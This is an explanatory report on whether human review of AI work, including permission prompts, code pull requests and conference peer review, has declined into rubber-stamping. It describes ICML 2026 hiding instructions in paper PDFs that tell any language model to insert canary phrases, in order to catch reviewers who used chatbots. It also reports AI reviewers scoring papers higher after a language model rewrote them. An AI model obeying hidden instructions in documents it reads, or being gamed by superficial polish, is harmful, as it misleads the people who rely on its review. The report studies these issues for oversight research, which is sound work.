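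Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people approve everything automatically more often as they gain experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise may come from users taking time to change the setting. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it was published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

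Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic thinks they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary, but acknowledges that they may instead be attempting harder tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled.

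Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Their reasons had little to do with danger. Interrupting is a good way to redirect a long task that has gone wrong, but a command that deletes files can finish before the user has read it.

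## How human review of AI-written code has changed

A developer reviewing a pull request has more time to decide than someone answering a permission prompt, and can ask the author questions. But the records of these reviews are less detailed. GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, records who commented, who approved and when, but not how long anyone spent reading. Researchers have had to use comments, approvals and delays to infer how closely reviewers read the code, and their results are mixed.

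### One company's doubled output

The fullest record is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A reviewer who delayed a change therefore also slowed progress toward the target. The company did not cap spending on AI tools, and the engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written changes, up from almost none.

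By the end of the period, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. He et al. divide human reviews into those with a written comment and silent approvals, in which the reviewer approves without commenting.

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
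| a silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| a review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by the end. If the starting shares held in early 2025, people commented on more changes than before, about 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the 100, even though the share fell. But silent approvals rose from 50 to nearly 150, and changes no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Among the changes people reviewed, the silently approved share rose from 56% to about 69%.

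The clearest change was a fall in human review coverage. Part of that fall was deliberate, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Unreviewed changes and machine approvals don't count as rubber-stamping. Any rubber-stamping is probably among the silent approvals, but the record can't show which of those changes the reviewer had read.

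He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled, which is the 3.1 divided by the 1.5. That calculation includes pull requests that no person reviewed. Without them, the increase is smaller:

3.1 × (0.68 / 0.89) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.6

This calculation is valid only if all the figures use the same baseline. The volume figure uses January to April 2025, and He et al. report the growth in reviewers alongside it, so those two baselines appear to match. They don't give a starting month for the 89% coverage figure. If coverage had already fallen to 80% by early 2025, the result would be nearly 1.8.

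A second calculation suggests that the baselines are close enough. By the same method, commented reviews per reviewer should have grown by a factor of about 1.1 and silent approvals by a factor of about two. He and colleagues found a similar pattern for the median reviewer, whose commented reviews stayed flat at about three a month while silent approvals roughly doubled, though medians and averages can differ.

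The doubling measures how much work arrived for each reviewer, and the 1.6-fold increase measures how much of it people handled, but neither accounts for the size of the changes. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so reviewers may have had more than 1.6 times as much to read, unless the changes they skipped were the large ones.

The company sped up by sending fewer changes through commented review, which remained slower than before. At first, 90% of the merged changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged changes, the equivalent figure peaked near 66 hours and then fell.

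### More comments on AI-labelled changes

Some of He and colleagues' results are evidence against rubber-stamping of AI-written code. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the June 2025 announcement, the AI-labelled ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They were as likely as the others to get a human review and went through no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret the extra comments as a sign of greater reviewer engagement.

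This is consistent with the fall in coverage, because a comparison within each month can't detect a decline that affects all changes together. AI-labelled and other changes were equally likely to get a human review, which suggests that the decline was roughly of this kind. The comparison is least informative about early 2026, when nearly every change was AI-labelled, leaving few others to compare. The longer time to merge is hard to interpret, since a pull request can sit untouched for most of a day and be read for only two minutes.

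He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. It would probably have risen if reviewers had started approving everything. But the drop doesn't prove that reviewers rejected more, because authors sometimes abandon their own pull requests, and agents make it easy to open ones that are never merged.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end of the study period. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The results are weak evidence that review still worked, because developers often repair faults without reverting the earlier change, and some faults take months to appear.

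The company also suited AI tools unusually well, because it had many new codebases as well as its uncapped spending. Other firms may have seen a smaller rise in volume and less pressure on their reviewers.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. It found no recorded review for 61% of the pull requests, and visible human participation in only 16%.

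The 61% figure depends heavily on which projects are included. In projects where the sample contained both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the humans' had no recorded review. In the remaining projects, about 74% of the agents' pull requests had none. In some of these projects, one person may run the agent and merge the results, with no colleague to review them.

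In the projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Among pull requests that received any review, however, people reviewed 25% of the human-written ones without an AI agent taking part, compared with 8% of the agent-written ones.

Human comments on agent-written pull requests were also more often instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error (26%, compared with 2% on human-written pull requests). A reviewer may give an instruction after reading the code carefully, or may just be passing on what an automated test reported. Duma and colleagues put most of the remaining comments in a category that mixes technical criticism with "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), because they could not reliably separate the two.

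Duma and colleagues found no visible human participation in 84% of agent-written pull requests, but they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. By that rule, people at the company in He and colleagues' study failed to review 61% of pull requests at the start and 79% at the end, which is not far below 84%. The 61% consists mostly of silent approvals, and some of those reviewers presumably did read the code, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds.

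### The same reviewers, months later

A fall in comments across a whole project may only mean that different people are reviewing. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, avoided this problem by following individual reviewers. From AIDev, the public collection of agent-written pull requests that Duma and colleagues also used, they selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests and who together wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. They compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

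Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. These rates are far below the 97% for permission prompts because most of these reviews were comments that neither approved nor requested changes, an option GitHub gives reviewers. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

Requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the first tenth of people's reviews to 5.6% in the last tenth, and comments attached to particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues think the agents' pull requests spent longer in a queue and people then spent less time inspecting them.

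Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation: reviewers look less hard after a run of good experiences. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust in an agent would approve more often but inspect just as closely, whereas reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. This argument fails because the number of comments doesn't measure how closely someone inspected the code. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more and comment less, having found less to object to. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all four main agents received updates during 2025 and that they had no measure of code quality.

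Approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. The same pattern could appear without rubber-stamping if the agents got better, or if they took over the easy work and left people with the difficult changes. The median size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, which is weak evidence that they did not become easier to review.

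The shift was clear only for GitHub's Copilot, where approvals rose by 9.1 percentage points. For the other three agents, the margin of error included no change, though the samples were small (18 reviewers for Cursor). Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's growing experience from that of passing time, and found that experience mattered more. The two effects are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as time passes.

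### Who counts as a reviewer

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in another collection of public pull requests. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen close to the level for human-written ones, about 14%. Developers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then begun treating it more like a colleague's.

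Agarwal and colleagues present this as a conflict with Yu's result, but both could be right. Yu's data end in July 2025, about when the decline in unreviewed changes begins. The two studies also measure different things, since Agarwal's figure shows whether anyone reviewed a change and Yu's figures describe what reviewers did during a review. More changes could get a review while each review became lighter.

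Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such results are fragile. In their data, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent reviewer. Agents' pull requests therefore get more independent review than humans' do if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

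A developer who gives an AI a coding task didn't write the resulting code and can read it as a newcomer would. But the developer also chose the task, wants it finished, and may have put a misunderstanding into the instructions that they won't notice in the code. A second person is much better at catching that kind of mistake.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in human feedback between merged pull requests opened from an agent's own account and those opened by a person who had worked with an agent. In the first group, only 83 of 4,751 (1.7%) had no feedback from a person other than the creator. The share was 79% in the second group and 19.8% for people working without an agent.

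Most of the gap between 1.7% and 79% probably comes from how the study assigns authorship. When the agent's account opens the pull request, the developer who asked for the work counts as an outside reviewer. When the developer opens it, the study treats their review as an author checking their own work and leaves it out of the figures. The tasks may have differed too, but a team could move its changes from one group to the other just by switching which account opens the pull requests.

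Gao and colleagues also examined code ownership. They used each project's history to find who had last edited each line before the first AI-assisted pull request, and treated anyone who owned no lines as a non-owner. Non-owners opened most of the AI-assisted pull requests, and 87% of their merged pull requests had no outside feedback, compared with 61% for the contributors who owned the most code.

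In work without AI, non-owners received more comments on average than the leading owners, as one might expect. Gao and colleagues emphasise that AI-assisted work reverses this. But the reversal depends on the measure, because even in work without AI, non-owners were more likely to get no outside feedback, by 23% to 15%.

Non-owners' AI-assisted pull requests merged in a little over four hours on average, which would be worrying if maintainers were merging strangers' code unread. But a stranger on GitHub needs someone with permission to accept their change, so the speed suggests that some of these "non-owners" were insiders merging their own work. They may have joined too recently to own any lines, or used a second account that Gao and colleagues did not link to their first. Gao and colleagues suspect that many of the tasks were easy, but did not examine what the changes contained.

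### Longer conversations and selective attention

When reviewers object to something in agent-written code, they tend to discuss it for slightly longer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations attached to specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds over agent-written code than over human-written code. This fits the extra comments at He and colleagues' company.

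Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) were between a human reviewer and an agent-written change. Every conversation began with a comment, so the analysis leaves out changes that were approved without comment or never discussed, and it can't show whether people were reviewing less overall. More rounds of conversation might mean closer scrutiny, or that the agent needed repeated instructions. When people reviewed human-written code, their conversations led to a related code change more often than conversations involving an AI agent did.

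The same data raise doubts about how far an AI reviewer can replace a human one. Developers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. Of the conversations that AI reviewers started, between 85% and 87% ended after the first comment. Many of the suggestions may have been poor, but developers may also have ignored good ones. Either way, the rise in AI review from 19% to 84% at He and colleagues' company doesn't mean that anyone acted on what the tools found.

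Changes that only an AI tool has commented on are not always merged either. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared 281 agent-written pull requests that had comments only from AI reviewers with 1,176 that had comments only from people. Projects merged 45.2% of the first group and 68.4% of the second. The AI comments may have discouraged contributors, and the paper found that many of them did not concern serious problems. But people may also have ignored pull requests they never wanted. The share still open was twice as large in the AI-only group (20% against 10%), as would be expected if nobody was interested.

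In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer after its launch in February 2025. Maintainers initially received more pull requests and had more reviewing to do. Reviews became faster for pull requests from people but slower for those from automated accounts. Most of these accounts followed fixed rules rather than using a language model, so the slowdown is only loosely relevant to coding agents.

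Reviewers may also leave a pull request without comments because they have decided to spend their time elsewhere. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries how they decide whether an AI-written change deserves review. Most did not reject such changes on principle. They were willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, explained its purpose, and had been tested beyond the project's automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later.

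Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to the reviewer when these things are missing. Reviewers said they would be more likely to postpone such a change, send it to someone else or reject it. These are self-reports, and reviewers may be less selective when they are tired. But if they behave as they say, some pull requests lack a recorded review because a reviewer looked briefly at the description and reasonably decided to wait.

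A polished description and a set of tests may be becoming less reliable signs that the person submitting code understands it. An agent can write both as easily as it writes the code, even if the submitter understands none of it. The reviewer then has to question the submitter to find out.

### Reading that leaves no trace

All these studies miss some of the review that takes place. A maintainer can read a change line by line, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment, as Duma and colleagues point out. Two colleagues can settle their disagreements about a change on a call. Both changes look unexamined in the record.

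GitHub doesn't record review that happens before a pull request opens, and this gap is bigger for AI-written code. A developer may read each edit as the agent makes it, run the program, throw away three attempts and submit the fourth. GitHub then shows a change that merged in minutes with no discussion, as it would if the developer had submitted the first attempt unread. A fall in comments can therefore mean either that a team now checks code earlier or that it has stopped checking.

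The record can also make review look more thorough than it was. He and colleagues identified automated reviews by account name, activity patterns and standard wording, so a comment that a model drafted and a person posted could be counted as human. Even a reviewer who read a line closely enough to write their own comment about a variable's name might have missed a fault in the next line.

Surveys of whether developers understand the code they approve can fill part of the gap, but tool logs are of limited help. For example, He and colleagues had the company's usage data for its coding tools, which recorded the number of AI-written lines for each developer each month and how often the developer accepted the tools' suggestions, but not whether anyone had read the lines first.

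## How peer review has coped with AI-assisted papers

Conferences and journals usually expect peer reviewers to write a report. A detailed report used to be good evidence that someone had read the paper, but a chatbot can now produce one from the PDF within minutes, so researchers need other signs that the reviewer read it. Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, especially the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

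### ICLR's acceptance rate

In its retrospective on the 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions, of which it accepted 5,355. Its 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each and four per paper. According to a fact sheet from ICLR (2026), submissions rose 68% in a year while the number of reviewers rose 18%, so there were 42% more papers per reviewer. The fact sheet counts 21,674 reviewers, perhaps because it includes people who signed up but never filed a review.

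The accepted papers made up 27% of submissions but 39% of the 13,763 papers that received a decision. Most of the difference comes from the 5,042 papers that authors withdrew. The organisers also rejected 779 outright for breaking the conference's rules. If most of the withdrawals were because of poor reviews, the reviewers had in effect turned those papers down, and 27% better describes the reviewing.

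Neither percentage measures how closely anyone read the papers. A code reviewer who stops reading can approve everything, which raises the approval rate. Conference reviewers instead give scores, and area chairs (senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend decisions) compare the papers. If the area chairs accept the best-scoring 39%, the acceptance rate will be 39% even if every reviewer scores at random. The acceptance rate fell from 32% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but weaker papers or limited space could explain that as easily as stricter reviewing.

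A security breach during reviewing for the 2026 conference showed how little can be learned from such totals. Someone exploited a flaw in the website that handles ICLR's reviews and released the names of many authors and reviewers, and reports of threats and collusion followed. The organisers froze the discussion between authors and reviewers, restored the scores from before it began, and asked new area chairs to infer how it would have ended. Acceptance then tracked reviewers' opinions much as in previous years. The organisers took this as a sign that their solution had worked, but it also means that a conference's totals can look normal even when it cuts short the stage in which reviewers answer objections and correct their mistakes.

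### Reviews written by chatbots

ICLR allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) estimated that 15,899 of the 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated and that over half involved AI in some way. Pangram sells software that detects AI-written text. The version Emi used sorts each review into one of five categories, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated.

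As a control, Emi ran the software on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It labelled about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated, so few of the 15,899 flagged reviews are likely to have been written without AI. But the control can't show how many of these reviewers skipped the paper. If a reviewer read for three hours, typed rough notes and asked a chatbot to write them up, the software might well label the result fully AI-generated.

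Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result, and Emi ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. ICLR's check was more cautious. The organisers ran two detectors on every review, told area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-generated, and left them to decide whether a flagged review was bad. They didn't publish how many reviews were flagged.

Emi found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He argues that reviewers must have let chatbots judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because the scores wouldn't change if chatbots only phrased the reviewers' opinions. This doesn't follow if reviewers who use chatbots differ from those who don't. *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which AI-assisted reviews were more common among reviewers who felt less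 confident and submitted close to the deadline. Such reviewers might give higher scores even without a chatbot.

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used the GPTZero detector to study 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. After subtracting the detector's error rate on reviews from earlier years, they estimated that people had used AI to help write at least 15.8% of the reviews. Reviewers who used AI might have received better papers, so they compared reviews of the same paper. Scores in AI-assisted reviews were 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the scores differed, the AI-assisted review had the higher one 53.4% of the time.

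That small difference may have affected decisions. Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper on a similar topic that had none and whose other reviewers had given identical scores. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points, above a base acceptance rate of 73.6%, so roughly one borderline paper in 20 may have been accepted because one of its reviewers used AI. Reviewers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the effect may come from differences between reviewers who use it and those who don't.

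The direction of the bias isn't settled either. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a blog post, notes that earlier community analyses found AI-written reviews harsher than human ones. It also describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews, both marked as 100% AI-generated by Pangram's software. Copying a rejection from a chatbot involves as little examination of the paper as rubber-stamping an approval.

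Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, used Pangram's labels to compare how well human and AI review scores matched the final decisions on 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. The average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. The human average had an advantage because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score. Area chairs may also have recognised weak AI reviews and discounted them, in which case a second layer of human review was still working.

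Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviews resembled one another more closely than other reviews did. The difference was small at the real conference but larger among reviews the researchers generated themselves. One stock phrase, "if not, can you comment on", appeared in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13.3% of papers. Having several reviewers is useful mainly because they notice different things, so two people who paste a paper into similar chatbots may add little more than one. Authors can also exploit AI reviewers. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers without improving the research, AI reviewers scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average.

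Emi found that reviewers gave lower scores to submissions containing more AI-generated text, so they were not simply approving AI-written papers. However, the detection software classified only 9% of submissions as more than half AI-generated. Reviewers may have recognised weak research or disliked the prose.

### Invented references in accepted papers

Language models sometimes invent references. An invented reference is unusually good evidence about review because anyone can check whether the cited paper exists, and nobody has to argue over whether inventing it is a fault. Staff at GPTZero, which also sells a reference checker, used it to scan 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented references in 53 papers, though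 it gives the number of papers as 51 elsewhere on the page. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review (2026)* also gives 53 papers, but its data came from GPTZero, so it isn't independent confirmation of the count. GPTZero's definition includes real papers cited with fabricated authors or altered titles. After publication, one team whose paper was listed supplied the real reference it had meant to cite, which had a different title and mostly different authors from the printed version.

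The NeurIPS board made a similar point in a statement to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. An author might give a chatbot a partial description of a real source, ask for a formatted reference, and get back a wrong one. The research could still be sound. But the board also said it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations, so reviewers who missed one did not meet the conference's own standard.

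When reviewers miss a faulty reference, how much that reveals about their reading depends on the error. Missing a wrong year beside a plausible title shows only that nobody looked the reference up, and a reviewer can study the proofs and experiments closely without looking up any references. Some of the errors on GPTZero's list were visible without looking anything up. One paper twice cited an author called "Firstname Lastname". Another had 13 invented references, three of them with identification numbers ending in "XXXX". Either nobody paid attention to those reference lists, or someone noticed the errors and let the papers through. The reviewers may still have read the rest of each paper.

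These counts can't give a detection rate. GPTZero scanned only accepted papers, so any that reviewers rejected for invented references are missing from its data.

Other conferences have the same problem, and it appears to be growing. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, the largest conference in its comparison, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Both increases could have happened without any decline in review, since reviewers who never checked references would let through more invented ones as more authors used chatbots.

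ICLR 2026 used an automated system to compare the references in each submission with several databases and a web search. The system raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs looked at the flagged references and programme chairs then checked them all by hand. The organisers rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had examined it, and authors could appeal. This human review was substantive, though limited to one narrow question, and it was feasible because the software had reduced how much people needed to read.

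### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a more direct method to catch reviewers who had relied on chatbots. It assigned each reviewer either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the ban, so everyone under the ban had agreed to it.

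*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the file and pasted the chatbot's answer into the review form, the phrases usually came with it. Someone writing independently would almost never use the same pair, since the odds of drawing any particular pair are below one in ten billion.

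The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. A person checked each case, partly to exclude reviewers who had noticed the hidden text and were only pointing it out. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation across all the reviews at 0.0001. They deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a language model in more than half of theirs.

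ICML required authors to nominate one qualified reviewer for each submission, and warned that it might also reject all the papers of any reviewer who failed in their duties. The organisers rejected 497 submissions linked to 398 of the reviewers they had caught.

The 1% is a minimum for careless copying. In tests before the submission deadline, most language models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. Correcting for the times they didn't would raise the total to about 1,000 reviews, but would still miss reviewers who reworded the answer or deleted the phrases. The method was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so anyone who had heard about it could avoid it. All 795 reviews came from reviewers under the ban, but the 1% is their share of all reviews, including those written under the permissive policy. The share among reviews written under the ban is therefore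 higher.

ICML's 1% doesn't contradict Pangram's 21% at ICLR, where reviewers could use AI and the software classified reviews by writing style. The hidden phrases give much stronger proof, but only that a language model processed the file and that its words ended up in the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues decline to judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Some of those reviewers may also have read the paper themselves.

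### AI help from the organisers

Two conferences have openly offered AI help with reviewing. One was AAAI-26, a large general AI conference, where all 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced all the AI reviews in under a day for less than $1 per paper. The AI review replaced no human reviewer and gave no score or recommendation, so reviewers could borrow its criticisms but had to reach their own verdict.

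In an optional survey, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Participants also thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Among reviewers and the senior committee members above them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught.

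Only 13.8% of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. If the AI found errors that people would miss, one might expect it to change more minds. The extra errors may have been too small to affect the verdict, or reviewers may have given the AI review little thought. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It drew only 1,434 responses about AI reviews from a committee of more than 28,000 people. The organisers who ran the pilot also wrote the evaluation.

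The timing of an AI review probably matters. In *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering*, Parra, Haiduc and colleagues (2026) recommend withholding it until all the reviewers have submitted their own reports and had a first discussion. This would prevent the AI review from influencing their judgement the way wrong AI advice influenced the radiologists in earlier experiments.

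ICLR took this approach in 2025 with a tool that commented on the reviews rather than the papers. After a reviewer submitted a report, the tool checked it for vague or unprofessional remarks and emailed optional suggestions. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which a reviewer complained that a paper ignored earlier studies. The tool prompted the reviewer to say which aspects of those studies the authors should discuss.

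The organisers tested the tool in a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews. Chen and colleagues report that the revisions made reviews clearer and more informative, and that authors and reviewers engaged with each other more. They also found that reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper.

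This is good evidence that a prompt can improve a written review. It's weaker evidence that reviewers examined the papers more closely, since they could make many of the suggested changes without reopening the paper. But someone who had never read the paper would struggle to answer a question like the one about earlier studies without asking a chatbot.

### Overload before chatbots

AI can't be blamed for all shallow reviews, because peer review was already inconsistent. Experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021 found that separate committees often disagreed about the same papers. Bogner and Verdecchia cite surveys in empirical software engineering in which respondents considered about a third of reviews useless or misleading.

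Reviewers' workloads have also grown. At ASE, a software-engineering conference, submissions rose from 408 in 2020 to 1,136 in 2025. The committee more than doubled, but Parra and colleagues calculate that the average member's load still rose from 8.27 papers to 10.45. Conferences can avoid this by recruiting more reviewers, though the new ones may have less experience. AAAI's committee nearly tripled for 2026, while its submissions roughly doubled.

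Chatbots could worsen the overload by making papers easier to produce. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which more papers push reviewers towards superficial assessment, which rewards authors for writing papers that merely look good. The conference in the model keeps issuing decisions throughout. The model shows how this cycle could sustain itself, but its inputs are illustrative and don't come from a real conference.

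Bogner and Verdecchia surveyed 120 software-engineering reviewers in 2026. A total of 110 said that a heavy workload or competing priorities stopped them from writing better reviews, and 64 said they had received papers too far from their expertise. Asked what was wrong with other people's reviews of the same papers, 82 said they were shallow or very short, and 20 mentioned AI-generated reviews. Although 103 rated their own reviews as high or very high quality, only 29 said the same of the reviews they received. The survey may have attracted unusually diligent people, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on reviewers' accounts of their own care.

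## What approval, override and time records can reveal

Reviewers tend to rate their own reviews highly, so logs are a better place to start when checking how closely they read. Review software already records each decision and its time. An analyst can compute several indicators from these records, but any of them can look bad even when reviewers are careful.

### Approval rates and silent approvals

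The approval rate is more informative when it is based on reviewers' first decisions, because final decisions hide the reviews that led to fixes. Suppose a reviewer sends back 4 of 10 changes, the authors fix them, and the reviewer then approves all 10. The approval rate is 60% based on first decisions and 100% based on final ones.

The approval-rate formula implies that even a first-decision approval rate near 100% is suspicious only if other evidence shows that the work contains faults. The analyst also has to exclude bot activity from the review data. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots accounted for about 38% of review entries and about half of all comments. Duma and colleagues warn that review figures are hard to interpret as signs of human oversight once agents take part in reviews.

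The share of silent approvals is their number divided by the number of all human approvals. As in the GitHub studies, a rising share may mean that reviewers are reading less, that the code is better, or that discussion is happening elsewhere.

*The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a lack of discussion goes with worse software. The study covered two releases of Qt and one of ITK, both open-source projects, and included only components in which someone had reviewed every change. It modelled how many defects developers fixed in each component in the six months after release, allowing for earlier defects and the number of occasional contributors. In all three releases, components with more undiscussed changes had more defects. The share of changes that reviewers approved too quickly mattered in only one release,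 as did the share that only the author had approved.

Approvals without comments are worth counting, although neglect could explain part of their link to defects. In some Qt components that supported an older version of the software, over 90% of changes had no discussion, and McIntosh and colleagues suspect that the team had turned its attention to newer features. Neglected code might accumulate defects whether or not reviewers commented on it.

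An overall share can also hide sensible choices about what to review. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found no review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. They think these projects chose what to review by how risky it looked. An analyst should therefore split silent approvals by type of change too, since silence is much weaker evidence of rubber-stamping on a spelling correction than on code that handles payments.

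### Overrides and clinical alerts

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. A rate near zero may mean that the reviewer accepts everything unread, or that the AI is nearly always right. A high rate isn't reassuring either, judging by hospitals' decades of experience with high override rates, even though it shows that the reviewer is willing to disagree with the AI.

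When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination, which the doctor can override by going ahead. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, describes a study of two university hospitals in which doctors overrode 2,280 of 2,455 alerts (93%). Another study, at two large medical centres, found that the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* cites override rates as high as 96%.

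A doctor who dismisses every warning is behaving much like a developer who approves every permission prompt, because both choose the response that lets them carry on working. The doctor's override rate is near 100% and the developer's is near zero only because the doctor has to override a warning to continue, while the developer has to approve a request.

But a 93% override rate doesn't prove that doctors had stopped reading the alerts, because many of them were irrelevant. The systematic review defines alert fatigue as a decline in a doctor's response to one type of alert after repeated exposure. To show fatigue in that sense, a study has to compare doctors' responses to the same type of alert, of the same quality, at different times. The rise between 2004 and 2013 fits the definition, but an increase in bad warnings from the software could also have caused it.

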